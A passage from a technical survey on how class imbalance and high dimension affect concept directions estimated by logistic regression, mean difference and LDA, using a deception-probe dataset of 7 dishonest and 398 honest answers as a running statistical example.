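Owen's theorem has two conditions. The first is that the average of $e^{w^\top h}$ over the negatives' distribution must be finite, so the distribution can't have heavy tails. Owen replaced the normal distribution in the example with a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. The slope then fell from 0.12 with 10 negatives to 0.0000095 with 100,000. As negatives accumulate, some lie far beyond the positive at $x=1$, and any appreciable slope would give them high predicted probabilities of being positive.

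The second condition is that the negatives must surround the positive mean. In every direction from $\hat\mu_1$, at least some minimum fraction of the negatives must lie at least some minimum distance further out. Owen's counterexample has negatives spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with one positive at 0.5 and another at 2. The positive mean is 1.25, which no weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 can equal. The slope grew from 2.85 with 10 negatives to 9.54 with 100,000 and showed no sign of levelling off. Each of these datasets still has a finite logistic fit because the positive at 0.5 sits among the negatives, so a finite limit as negatives are added requires more overlap than a finite fit to one dataset.

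A similar failure can occur when a binary feature is never active among the negatives, because the positive mean then lies on or beyond the edge of their range. In activation space, the condition often fails because there are fewer negatives than dimensions. The 398 honest answers in the deception example would all lie in a flat subspace of at most 397 dimensions, so they can't surround any point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

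### Why only the average of the positives matters

The fitting equations weight each positive by one minus its predicted probability. When positives are rare enough, every positive has a predicted probability near zero, so all their weights are almost exactly 1. The positives then affect $w$ only through their sum, so how they are distributed around their mean has no effect.

Owen tested this on a dataset of 29,812 chemical compounds with six features, of which 608 (2.0%) were active against a biological target. He replaced all 608 active compounds with a single made-up compound with their average feature values. The two largest coefficients went from 4.63 and 4.81 to 4.62 and 4.98, small changes compared with their standard errors of 0.70 and 0.85. The two coefficient vectors were 1.2 degrees apart, and the scores from the two fits had a correlation of 0.9999. The intercept fell from −3.7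 to −10.1, about as expected when the number of positives is divided by 608.

This dataset has about the same share of positives as the deception example, but it has hundreds of positives and six features, so it doesn't show that the same substitution would be harmless with seven positives and thousands of coordinates.

The dependence on the average can be a weakness. If some dishonest answers are false claims and others are omissions, and the two kinds form separate clusters, the limiting direction depends on an average that lies between the clusters, where there may be no dishonest answers. Owen suggests fitting one logistic regression per cluster and pooling the predictions. Owen also recommends removing outliers among the positives or shrinking them towards the mean.

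Glasserman and Li give another interpretation of the limit. Among all distributions with mean $\hat\mu_1$, they find the one closest to the negatives in relative entropy, and so hardest to tell apart from them. Owen's direction gives the best possible score for separating the negatives from this worst case. For Gaussian negatives, the worst case is a Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, so in the limit logistic regression gives the same direction as it would if the positives had the same covariance as the negatives. Glasserman and Li expect such a score to do best when few false alarms are allowed. The recall figures in the two-dimensional example are consistent with this.

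The whole distribution of the negatives, on the other hand, affects the direction. Suppose the negatives form several Gaussian clusters, such as different types of honest answer. According to Owen's formula for mixtures, the tilt multiplies the weight of cluster $k$ by $\exp(w^\top\mu_k + \tfrac12 w^\top\Sigma_k w)$. Clusters that lie towards the positives gain weight exponentially, so the direction may depend mostly on the honest answers that look most dishonest. The mean difference gives every negative equal weight.

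### How much imbalance the limit requires

Runge (2017), in *The Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors*, approached the limit by repeatedly copying the observed negatives. The equations for $w$ then differ from their limit by a term of order $n_1/n_0$. In simulations with binary features, the ordinary and limiting estimates were nearly identical even when the classes were balanced. One coefficient differed by 0.005 on average, compared with a standard deviation of 0.057. But Runge generated the labels from a logistic model, and a well-specified model has the same target at every class ratio. The agreement therefore provides little evidence about misspecified models, whose directions do change with the class ratio.

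The distance between the classes matters a great deal. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, kept the positives fixed and calculated how much the slope still varies with the particular negatives in the sample. For one feature with normally distributed negatives of variance 1, the variance of the slope around Owen's limit is approximately

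$$\frac{e^{z^2}(1+z^2)}{n_0}$$

where $z$ is the distance from $\mu_0$ to the positive mean in standard deviations. Solving for $n_0$ shows how many negatives would bring the standard deviation of the slope down to 0.1:

| Distance $z$ | Negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 540 |
| 2 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 8.1 million |

Goldman and Zhang give roughly $10^8$ for the last case, but this doesn't follow from their variance formula. Either number far exceeds the size of most datasets of labelled activations. Their simulations matched the formula well at $z=1$ and converged much more slowly at $z=2$. Owen's limit is therefore least accurate for concepts that are easy to detect.

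In several dimensions, the exponent $z^2$ becomes $(\hat\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\hat\mu_1-\mu_0)$. If the classes share a covariance matrix, noise in the average of seven positives in 4,096 dimensions adds about $4096/7 = 585$ to this exponent on average. Since $e^{585}$ is about $10^{254}$, no dataset could contain enough negatives for an unpenalised fit to approach its limit. Owen's theorem is directly useful when there are few features or many positives, but in raw activation space it mainly shows which quantities the direction tends to depend on.

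### Penalties and other losses

Most probes penalise the length of $w$, which changes the limit. Runge's rescaled likelihood makes the new limit easy to derive. Suppose the loss is a sum over examples, plus a ridge penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. For Gaussian negatives, the limit becomes

$$w = \left(\Sigma_0 + \frac{\lambda}{n_1} I\right)^{-1}(\hat\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

This is a regularised discriminant direction, and for a given penalty $\lambda$ the regularisation is stronger when there are fewer positives. A penalty that has little effect with 1,000 positives can dominate the fit with seven. In the two-dimensional example, $\lambda/n_1 = 4$ gives a direction at 32 degrees, between Owen's direction at 14 degrees and the mean difference at 45.

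Glasserman and Li cite a result that penalised weights shrink to zero under infinite imbalance, and they call such a classifier degenerate. The weights shrink if the loss is an average over all examples and the penalty stays fixed, because the positives' share of that average vanishes. But with a ridge penalty, the weight vector becomes parallel to the mean difference as it shrinks, so it still gives a usable direction. A lasso penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, eventually sets all of them to exactly zero.

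Changing the loss can also make the estimate depend on the positives' covariance again. Glasserman and Li proved that a broad family of losses shares Owen's limit, including any in which a badly misclassified positive's pull on the fit levels off or grows more slowly than exponentially. Some of these losses approach the limit slowly. With two positives at 0 and 1 and standard normal negatives, the limiting slope is 0.50. The slope from logistic regression averaged 0.50 by 1,000 negatives, but the slope from a loss whose pull grows linearly still averaged 0.54 at 100,000.

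Exponential losses have different limits. They charge a positive with score $s$ an amount proportional to $e^{-\gamma s}$ and a negative an amount proportional to $e^{(1-\gamma)s}$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value $\gamma = \tfrac12$ gives the loss behind AdaBoost, a well-known method for combining weak classifiers. The lowest-scoring positives now pull much harder than the others, so the spread of the positives matters even in the limit. For two Gaussian classes,

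$$w = \left[(1-\gamma)\Sigma_0 + \gamma\Sigma_1\right]^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, this is the direction with the highest AUC, however rare the positives are. The formula assumes there are enough positives to estimate their distribution. A single positive has no spread, so every $\gamma$ gives Owen's direction again.

Glasserman and Li tested these losses on US mortgages, predicting which borrowers would default within two years. They set each cut-off to catch 99% of defaulters in the training data, then measured the share of non-defaulters correctly classified in later data. This share was higher with $\gamma=0.9$ than with logistic regression in all 11 years, for example 36% against 30% in the first year and 42% against 33% in 2012. When they required few false alarms instead, small values of $\gamma$ did better.

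### The number of positives limits the precision

With Gaussian negatives, the limiting $w$ depends on the data only through the average of the $n_1$ positive activations. Owen concludes that the effective sample size is $n_1$, however many negatives there are.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a related result for a well-specified model in which both counts grow but positives become an ever smaller share. The error in the coefficients shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_1}$, rather than $1/\sqrt{n_0+n_1}$ as in ordinary theory. Wang simulated datasets with one feature and a true slope of 1:

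| Examples | Expected positives | Mean squared error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.007 |

The dataset grew a thousandfold and the squared error fell by a factor of nine, close to the eightfold increase in positives.

The same rule applies to related problems. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) finds that the size of the rarest class determines the convergence rate of a test for independence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models*, extend the rule to logistic models with a growing number of features, provided that the number of features that matter is small relative to the number of positives. A concept direction spread over thousands of coordinates would not meet that condition with only a handful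 of positives.

### Discarding negatives and copying positives

Wang proved that undersampling, or discarding some of the negatives, loses no precision in the limit as long as the remaining negatives still vastly outnumber the positives. If the two counts are comparable, the error shrinks at the same rate but has a larger variance. In a simulation with 100,000 examples and about 400 positives, cutting the negatives to roughly the number of positives clearly increased the error. Keeping more than a tenth of the negatives, or about 25 per positive, gave almost the same error as keeping them all.

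Runge gives a variance formula for a simple case with binary features. If the examples in each class are spread over the feature combinations in the same proportions, the variance of a coefficient is proportional to $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$ for $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives. This sum is $2/n_1$ with equal counts and $1.2/n_1$ with five negatives per positive, and it always stays above $1/n_1$, so the benefit of adding negatives levels off. King and Zeng accordingly advise against paying to collect more than about two to five negatives per positive, but they recommend using as many as possible if negatives are free. With 7 positives and 398 negatives already collected, discarding 391 negatives would save only computing time and would nearly double the variance in this simple case.

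After undersampling, a researcher can give the remaining negatives extra weight to make up for the discarded ones, or fit the smaller dataset as it is. Wang showed that the unweighted fit is at least as precise as the weighted one once its intercept is corrected. But this result assumes that the logistic model is correctly specified. If it isn't, only the weighted fit still estimates the same coefficients as a fit to the full dataset.

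Oversampling can't add information about the positives, and Wang found that it can lose some. In Wang's scheme, each positive receives a random number of extra copies, with mean $\lambda_c$. If the fit then reduces the weight of the positives to compensate, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{\lambda_c}{(1+\lambda_c)^2}$$

which peaks at 1.25 when $\lambda_c=1$. This loss comes entirely from the randomness, because some positives get more copies than others by chance. Copying every positive the same number of times and dividing its weight by that number would reproduce the original fit. Without the compensating weights, oversampling has a further cost. Once the copies are comparable in number to the negatives, the variance is larger still, even for a well-specified model.

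### Small-sample bias

Besides random error, logistic regression has a systematic error in small samples. Its coefficients are wrong on average, even when the model is well specified. King and Zeng derived an approximation for the intercept in a model with one feature whose slope is fixed at 1. With $n$ examples in total,

$$\text{bias}(\hat b) \approx \frac{\pi - 0.5}{n\,\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For 1 positive in 20 examples, the bias is $-0.45/0.95 = -0.47$. For 100 positives in 2,000, the share of positives is the same but the bias is −0.005. The 7-to-398 mix has a much lower share than either, and its bias is −0.07. When positives are rare, the bias is close to $-1/(2n_1)$, so the count of positives again matters more than their share.

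This bias makes the predicted probabilities too low. In King and Zeng's simulations, it affects the intercept directly and the other coefficients mainly as a consequence. But their general formula allows bias in every coefficient, and whether the bias changes the direction of $w$ depends on how the data are distributed.

For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, class imbalance does not bias the direction of the logistic regression weight vector $w$. An unpenalised fit gives the same scores after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so we can choose coordinates in which both classes are spherical. The problem is then symmetric about the line through the two means, so every dataset that tilts $w$ to one side of this line has an equally likely mirror image that tilts it to the other side. These errors cancel on average, and any remaining bias can only change the length of $w$.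 (This excludes separable samples, which have no finite fit.) In Owen's limit with Gaussian negatives, this bias also disappears, because $w$ is a linear function of the average of the positive examples.

The lengthening can be large. Rainey and McCaskey (2021), in *Estimating logit models with small samples*, simulated normally distributed features with 30 to 210 examples and positive shares of 28% to 50%. In the worst case, with 30 examples and nine features, the coefficient they tracked was 122% too large on average. They attribute the inflation to the curvature of the likelihood, which lets some samples push the estimate outwards further than equally likely samples pull it inwards. A vector twice the correct length would make a probe overconfident but would rank activations in the same order.

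Asymmetric features can turn the direction. Suppose two binary features are independent among the negatives, and feature $j$ is active in a fraction $\hat q_j$ of the positives and a fraction $p_j$ of the negatives. Owen's equation then has the solution

$$w_j = \log\frac{\hat q_j}{1-\hat q_j} - \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

The bias of the first logarithm has the same form as King and Zeng's formula, with $n_1$ in place of $n$ and the true fraction $q_j$ in place of $\pi$. With 20 positives, the bias is −0.09 for a feature active in 20% of them and zero for a feature active in half. If both features have a true weight of 1, the fitted weights average about $(0.91, 1)$, which is 2.8 degrees from the true direction.

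Random error is a much bigger problem than bias in this example. The two weights have standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.45, so a typical fit misses the true direction by about 20 degrees. Rainey and McCaskey also found that variance contributed more than bias to the excess error of ordinary logistic regression: 4 to 17 times as much with 30 examples, and 27 to 166 times as much with 210.

### Firth's penalty

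The usual remedy for small-sample bias is a penalty that the statistician David Firth proposed in 1993. Instead of the log-likelihood $\ell$, the fit maximises

$$\ell(w,b) + \tfrac12\log\det I(w,b), \qquad I(w,b) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\tilde h_i\tilde h_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$ and $\tilde h_i$ is its activation with a 1 appended for the intercept. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest at $p_i=0.5$, so the penalty pulls predictions away from 0 and 1.

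In a model with only an intercept, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a positive and half a negative to the data. With 1 positive among 20 examples, the intercept rises from $\log(1/19) = -2.94$ to $\log(1.5/19.5) = -2.56$, which offsets most of the bias of −0.47. With 100 positives among 2,000 examples, it rises by only 0.005.

Rainey and McCaskey found that Firth's penalty cut the worst bias in their simulations from 122% to 12%. It also reduced the variance. With 30 examples and nine features, the variance of ordinary logistic regression was up to 436% larger than that of the penalized version. King and Zeng compared the penalty with their own correction, which subtracts an estimate of the bias, and found that the two methods' results almost always differed by less than half a percent.

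These improvements don't necessarily carry over to a direction estimated from very imbalanced data. In Owen's limit with Gaussian negatives, the tilt leaves $\Sigma_0$ unchanged, and the penalty affects only the intercept. With the independent binary features above, the penalty also adjusts $w$. For each feature, it adds half a positive that has the feature and half a positive that lacks it. Runge, who also studied binary features, reports that the penalty does not reduce the variance much in the limit.

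*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) proves that estimates with Firth's penalty are finite, even for separable data, if the feature matrix has full column rank. A matrix of 405 activations with 4,096 coordinates each cannot have full column rank. The determinant of $I$ is then zero for every $w$, so the penalty is undefined unless the researcher first reduces the number of dimensions.

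*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) simulated datasets of 500 or 1,000 examples with 20 or 50 features and a positive share of 1% or 0.5%, which gives an average of 2.5 to 10 positives per dataset. Ordinary logistic regression often produced extreme scores and poor predictions on new data, and a ridge penalty prevented much of this. The simulation measured prediction quality by log loss, which punishes overconfident probabilities. Shortening the weight vector $w$ can improve log loss without bringing $w$ closer to the true direction, so the result is stronger evidence about the length of $w$ than about its direction.

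## Sampling error in the mean difference and in discriminant analysis

The average of a random sample equals the true mean on average, so the sample mean difference $\hat\delta$ is an unbiased estimate of the true difference between the class means, $\delta$, at any sample size and class ratio. All of its error is random, and a short formula gives its size.

### The error of the mean difference

The average of $n_1$ independent positives has covariance $\Sigma_1/n_1$, and the average of $n_0$ independent negatives has covariance $\Sigma_0/n_0$. The two averages come from different examples, so their errors are independent and the covariances add:

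$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_0}{n_0}$$

The trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the expected squared length of the error. In a space with many dimensions, the error has almost the same length in every sample and is nearly perpendicular to $\delta$. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the length of $\hat\delta$, and the cosine of its angle with the truth is approximately

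$$\cos(\hat\delta,\delta) \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1)/n_1 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_0)/n_0}}$$

The counts in this formula refer to independent examples. Five dishonest answers of 200 tokens each provide 1,000 token activations, but tokens from the same answer share a topic and style. If most of the variation is between answers, $n_1$ is much closer to 5 than to 1,000.

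A researcher can estimate the cosine without knowing the true direction. The training examples give the total variance within each class, which is enough to calculate the two noise terms. Subtracting both terms from $\lVert\hat\delta\rVert^2$ leaves an estimate of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$.

### Five positives in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, both classes have identity covariance, and the class means are 16 apart. Two examples of the same class are typically about 90 apart, so the gap between the means is small compared with the overall scatter. Along the line joining them, however, the means are 16 standard deviations apart.

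| Positives | Negatives | Cosine with the truth | Angle | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.78 | 39° | above 0.9999 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.48 | 61° | above 0.9999 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 68° | above 0.9999 |
| 5 | unlimited | 0.49 | 61° | above 0.9999 |

With 5 positives and 95 negatives, the positives contribute $4096/5 = 819$ to the squared error and the negatives contribute $4096/95 = 43$. Unlimited negatives would eliminate the second term but raise the cosine only from 0.48 to 0.49. The squared error cannot fall below the positives' contribution, which only more positives can reduce. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 68 positives, even with unlimited negatives.

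With an error of this size, most of the vector added in steering is noise. The raw estimate from 5 positives and 95 negatives has a length of about 33, twice that of the true difference. Adding it moves an activation by 16 in the right direction and by 29 in irrelevant directions. The effect of the irrelevant part depends on how the model responds to random perturbations, which the formula doesn't describe.

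### Dividing a fixed total

For the mean difference, we can use the formula to decide both how to divide a labelling budget and whether to discard negatives, which the introduction treated as separate choices.

For a fixed total $n = n_1 + n_0$, the error is smallest when

$$\frac{n_1}{n_0} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_0)}}$$

If both classes have the same total variance, an equal split is best. Splitting 100 labeled examples 5 to 95 then gives the same precision as 19 examples divided equally, so 81 of the labels are in effect wasted. If the positives have four times the total variance of the negatives, the best split is two positives for each negative. That split reduces the squared error by only 10% compared with an equal split, which never has more than twice the minimum squared error. An equal split is therefore a reasonable choice when the variances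 are unknown.

If the number of positives is fixed, each additional negative improves the estimate, but by less and less. With five positives, the cosine is 0.37 with 5 negatives, 0.45 with 25, and 0.48 with 95, and it approaches 0.49 as the number of negatives grows.

The deception dataset from the introduction has 7 positives and 398 negatives. If its activations had the same distribution as in the example, the mean difference would have a cosine of 0.55 with the true direction. Labelling about 200 examples of each class instead would raise the cosine to 0.93, but discarding 391 negatives to balance the classes would lower it to 0.42.

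### Why AUC hides the error

With an identity covariance, a direction at angle $\theta$ from $\delta$ has an AUC of $\Phi(\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta/\sqrt2)$. When the means are 16 apart, a direction 78 degrees from $\delta$ still has an AUC of 0.99. Subtracting a single negative example from a single positive one gives a direction whose cosine with $\delta$ is only 0.17 but whose AUC is 0.98.

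The noise in the estimated direction is spread over thousands of dimensions. When the estimate is used to score a new activation, the noise terms mostly cancel, while the small component along $\delta$ always shifts the score the same way. A high AUC therefore shows that the estimate contains some of the true direction, but not necessarily that the two are close.

AUC is more informative when the classes are closer together. If the means are 4 apart instead of 16, the true direction has an AUC of 0.998. The direction estimated from 50 positives and 50 negatives has an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.65 from 5 positives and 95 negatives, and 0.61 from 5 of each.

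### How noise moves the threshold

Sampling noise can also cause a large threshold error, even when the ranking is good. The simplest classifier based on the two averages is the nearest-mean rule, which gives a new activation the label of the closer average. This is the same as scoring the activation with $\hat\delta$ and putting the cut-off midway between the two averages.

In the example with 5 positives and 95 negatives, a new positive has an expected squared distance of 4,096 from the true positive mean. Error in the average of the five training positives adds 819, so the expected squared distance from that average is 4,915. The expected squared distance from the negatives' average is only 4,395, made up of 4,096 from the new positive's own scatter, 256 from the gap between the classes, and 43 from error in the negatives' average. In squared distance, the new positive is therefore closer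 on average to the negatives' average than to the positives' average.

The difference of 520 is 7.8 times the standard deviation among new positives, so the rule labels essentially every positive as negative. The AUC is still above 0.9999 because the positives score higher than the negatives, even though nearly all examples in both classes fall below the cut-off.

This shift is separate from the logarithm of the class ratio in the LDA intercept. That term is $\log(5/95) = -2.9$ here, while the noise moves the threshold by 388 on the same scale, so correcting the intercept for the class ratio, as King and Zeng recommend for logistic regression, would make almost no difference.

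The problem would show up on held-out positives but not in training accuracy. Each training positive is part of the average it is compared with, which pulls the average towards it. Its expected squared distance from that average is therefore only 3,277, and the rule classifies all five training positives correctly.

Anyone who judges a direction by the accuracy of this rule could draw the wrong conclusion about discarding negatives:

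| Positives | Negatives | Cosine | New positives caught | Caught after correcting the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.48 | 0% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Discarding 90 negatives makes the estimated direction worse, even though it seems to fix the classifier. The classifier improves only because equal counts give both class averages the same amount of noise, so the two resulting shifts cancel. Correcting the cut-off works better and keeps all the data.

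### Correcting the threshold

The remedy is to subtract the expected noise from each squared distance. If $\Sigma_1 = \Sigma_0 = I$, the rule then labels an activation positive when

$$\lVert h-\hat\mu_1\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\hat\mu_0\rVert^2 < d\left(\frac1{n_1}-\frac1{n_0}\right)$$

Huang, Tong and Zhao (2010), in *Bias-Corrected Diagonal Discriminant Rules for High-Dimensional Classification*, derived this boundary for classifying tumours by gene activity. Their rules divide each coordinate by its variance and ignore correlations between coordinates. Statisticians had proposed similar corrections in the 1970s, but mostly for data with more examples per class than features, where $d/n_1$ is small and the correction changes little.

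One of their calculations uses 20 examples of the rarer class, 100 of the other, and 874 features, with a squared distance of 10 between the means. Correcting the boundary raises the average of the two class accuracies by 20.6 percentage points. Their formulas imply that accuracy on the rarer class rises from 6% to 73%, while accuracy on the common class falls from 99.8% to 73%. The correction doesn't change the direction, which is too noisy for any cut-off to do well on both classes.

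Huang and colleagues proved that the correction raises this average as the number of features grows, provided that the squared distance between the means is at most twice the number of features. They also tried choosing the boundary by cross-validation, which did about as well as the formula with large samples but was unstable when either class was small. The formula needs only the total variance within each class, which is easier to estimate. In the 4,096-dimensional example, five positives are enough to estimate the total variance of their class to within about 1%.

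#### When the covariance is also unknown

LDA has to estimate a covariance matrix as well as the two means. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, worked out what each estimate costs when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. They assumed Gaussian classes with a common covariance $\Sigma$ and put the cut-off midway between the averages. With $y_1 = d/n_1$, $y_0 = d/n_0$ and $\Delta^2 = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the share of positives that LDA misses tends to

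$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta^2 - y_1 + y_0}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2+y_1+y_0}}\sqrt{1-\frac dn}\right)$$

The formula for the share of negatives misclassified is the same with $y_1$ and $y_0$ swapped in the numerator. The difference $y_1 - y_0$ is the threshold bias, which lowers the error rate for one class and raises it for the other. The sum $y_1 + y_0$ in the denominator is the noise in the mean difference, which also lowers the cosine. Estimating the covariance adds the factor $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, which depends on the total number of examples but not on the class ratio.

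Adding the following constant to the score removes the bias on average:

$$\frac{n-2}{n-d-3}\cdot\frac d2\left(\frac1{n_1}-\frac1{n_0}\right)$$

Wang and Jiang proved that the corrected rule is as accurate in the limit as one with the best intercept for the same direction. They tested it on simulated datasets with 100, 200 or 400 dimensions and 200 examples, of which 10 to 190 were in one class. The corrected rule made fewer errors than the original, and nearly as few as the rule with the best intercept.

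Their formulas separate the harm that a better threshold can repair from the harm that it can't. Take 100 dimensions and classes far enough apart that a perfect rule makes 10% errors, as in the simulations:

| Positives | Negatives | Positives missed | Average error | Average error after correction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 21% | 21% | 21% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 190 | 60% | 34% | 29% | 0.79 |

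Imbalance raises the average error by 13 percentage points. The correction removes 5 of them, and the other 8 come from a noisier direction, which also lowers the AUC.

#### Theory for an extreme minority

Mojiri, Khalili and Hamadani (2022), in *New Hard-thresholding Rules based on Data Splitting in High-dimensional Imbalanced Classification*, proved that LDA's error rate can tend to 1 for the minority class and 0 for the majority, even if the covariance is known exactly. This happens when both class counts grow, but the minority's share of the data tends to 0 and the number of dimensions grows faster than the minority count. Imbalance causes this failure only in combination with high dimension, because both error rates approach the best possible value if the number of dimensions stays fixed.

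The theorem also requires $\Delta^2$ to become negligible compared with $\sqrt{d/n_1}$, where $n_1$ is the minority count. Under that condition the AUC tends to 0.5, so the ranking fails too and adjusting the threshold cannot help. The 4,096-dimensional example is less extreme, with $\Delta^2 = 256$ and $\sqrt{4096/5} \approx 29$, so the ranking stays nearly perfect even though the rule misses every positive.

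To improve the classifier, Mojiri and colleagues split each class in half. They choose features with one half, compute a bias-corrected rule with the other, and average the scores over 30 random splits. They compared this method with an ordinary rule that selects features and classifies with the same data. In their simulation with 1,000 features, only two of which distinguish the classes, the average error rates over 100 datasets were:

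| Minority | Majority | Ordinary rule: minority, majority error | Corrected rule: minority, majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 67%, 16% | 40%, 43% |
| 10 | 100 | 35%, 20% | 25%, 28% |

With five minority examples, the mean of the two error rates fell only from 41.6% to 41.4%, as the new method mostly moved errors from the minority class to the majority class. With ten minority examples, the mean fell from 27.4% to 26.4%. With 3,000 features and the smaller dataset, the minority error fell from 74% to 44%, but the majority error again rose. Few features matter in these simulations, which favours feature selection, so the results are weak evidence about concept directions that are spread over thousands of coordinates.

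#### Recent extensions

Later work extends the correction to other discriminant rules. In *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2025) derived an error formula for regularised LDA that holds for finite samples as well as in the limit. They also corrected the threshold of a variant that adjusts unusually large and small variances separately. Their simulations used 200 examples, with 30 to 170 in one class, and 100, 200 or 400 dimensions. The corrected version made fewer errors than the uncorrected one when the class counts were unequal, and came close to the version with the best intercept.

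In *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal* (2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues studied directions that combine data from several related sources, such as hospitals. Their threshold correction is again half of $d/n_1 - d/n_0$, here multiplied by the weight of the source on which the classifier will run. They proved that, after this correction, class imbalance affects the limiting error only through $d/n_1 + d/n_0$, the noise in the mean difference.

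The simulations used three sources with 200 examples each and 100 dimensions, and varied the number of positives per source from 30 to 170. The correction removed much of the extra error at the most unequal splits and made little difference near 100 positives. The sum $d/n_1 + d/n_0$ is 3.9 with 30 positives and 170 negatives, compared with 2 for equal counts, so each source's mean difference still contains nearly twice as much noise even when the threshold is correct.

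### Estimating the pooled covariance

Noise in the class averages depends mainly on the rarer class, while the pooled covariance is estimated mostly from the common class. Each class of $n_k$ examples provides $n_k - 1$ independent deviations from its average, so with 5 positives and 95 negatives, the positives provide 4 of the 98 deviations, or about 4% of the information about the covariance.

If the classes have the same covariance, this is not a problem, because a negative is as useful as a positive for estimating it. Spinnato, Roubaud and colleagues (2015) make this point in *Detecting Single-trial EEG Evoked Potential using a Wavelet Domain Linear Mixed Model*, a study of brain signals that follow mistakes, which are much rarer than correct responses. They add that when the covariances differ, the pooled estimate is close to the majority's covariance, which changes the target of LDA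 as described earlier. Estimating a separate covariance for each class avoids this, but the minority's estimate is unreliable when that class has few examples.

The total number of examples matters much more than the class ratio here. Wang and Jiang's limits apply to the 4,096-dimensional example if there are 8,192 training examples. The LDA direction's cosine with the true direction is then the mean difference's cosine multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.5} = 0.71$. This gives 0.70 with equal classes and 0.69 with 5% positives, both lower than the 0.78 that the mean difference reaches with 50 examples of each class. LDA does worse because it estimates the covariance matrix, which in this example is the identity and gives no useful information.

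#### Fewer examples than dimensions

The pooled covariance has at most $n-2$ directions with non-zero variance, so it is singular when $d$ exceeds $n-2$. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, then with 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions the pooled covariance has zero variance in 3,998 directions. Its total variance is still about right, so the variance in each of the other 98 directions is roughly 42.

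The pseudo-inverse, a common substitute for the inverse, inverts the matrix in those 98 directions and maps all the others to zero. This discards about 98% of the squared length of $\hat\delta$. With 5 positives and 95 negatives, the cosine falls from 0.48 to about 0.07 and the AUC from nearly 1 to about 0.80.

Adding a constant to the diagonal, as described in the introduction, is much safer. A common version, called shrinkage, takes a weighted average of the pooled covariance $S$ and a multiple of the identity:

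$$S_\gamma = (1-\gamma)S + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Spinnato and colleagues describe this form, which preserves the total variance. At $\gamma = 1$, LDA becomes the mean difference. At small values, it nearly ignores the 98 directions in which the training examples vary and uses the mean difference in the other 3,998. In the example, the cosine stays between 0.47 and 0.48 for every positive $\gamma$, so shrinkage prevents the collapse but doesn't improve on the mean difference. This is because downweighting any direction doesn't help when the covariance is spherical.

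### Uneven variances

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which is one reason the discriminant directions that Sadeghi and Becker computed were far from parallel to the mean differences.

To see the effect, keep the total variance at 4,096 but put half of it in 64 directions. Each of these has variance 32, and each of the others has variance of about 0.5. Suppose that $\delta$ still has length 16 and lies among the low-variance directions. The trace is unchanged, so the mean difference has the same cosines as before. Its AUC is different:

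| Positives | Negatives | Cosine | AUC, equal variances | AUC, uneven variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.78 | above 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.48 | above 0.9999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.37 | above 0.9999 | 0.87 |

Half of the squared error in $\hat\delta$ now lies in the 64 high-variance directions. New activations also vary most in these directions, so the errors no longer cancel as well when we use the direction to score an activation. With 5 positives and 95 negatives, the nearest-mean rule still misses about 99% of positives. Correcting its cut-off raises accuracy to only 86% in each class, compared with 99.99% when the variances were equal.

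Downweighting the high-variance directions can now help a lot. With 5 positives and 95 negatives, LDA with slight shrinkage raises the AUC from 0.94 to about 0.996 and the cosine from 0.48 to about 0.53, according to a random-matrix approximation. With 5 positives and 5 negatives, the AUC rises only from 0.87 to 0.88, because ten examples are too few to estimate well which directions have high variance.

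Extra negatives therefore help LDA more than they help the mean difference. With five positives and unlimited negatives, the mean difference still has a cosine of 0.49 and an AUC of 0.94. LDA can learn the common covariance exactly, which raises its cosine to 0.62 and its AUC to nearly 1. The remaining error comes from the average of the five positives. This advantage depends on the positives having roughly the same covariance as the negatives. If the positives vary strongly in directions where the negatives don't, the negatives' covariance doesn't reflect the noise there.

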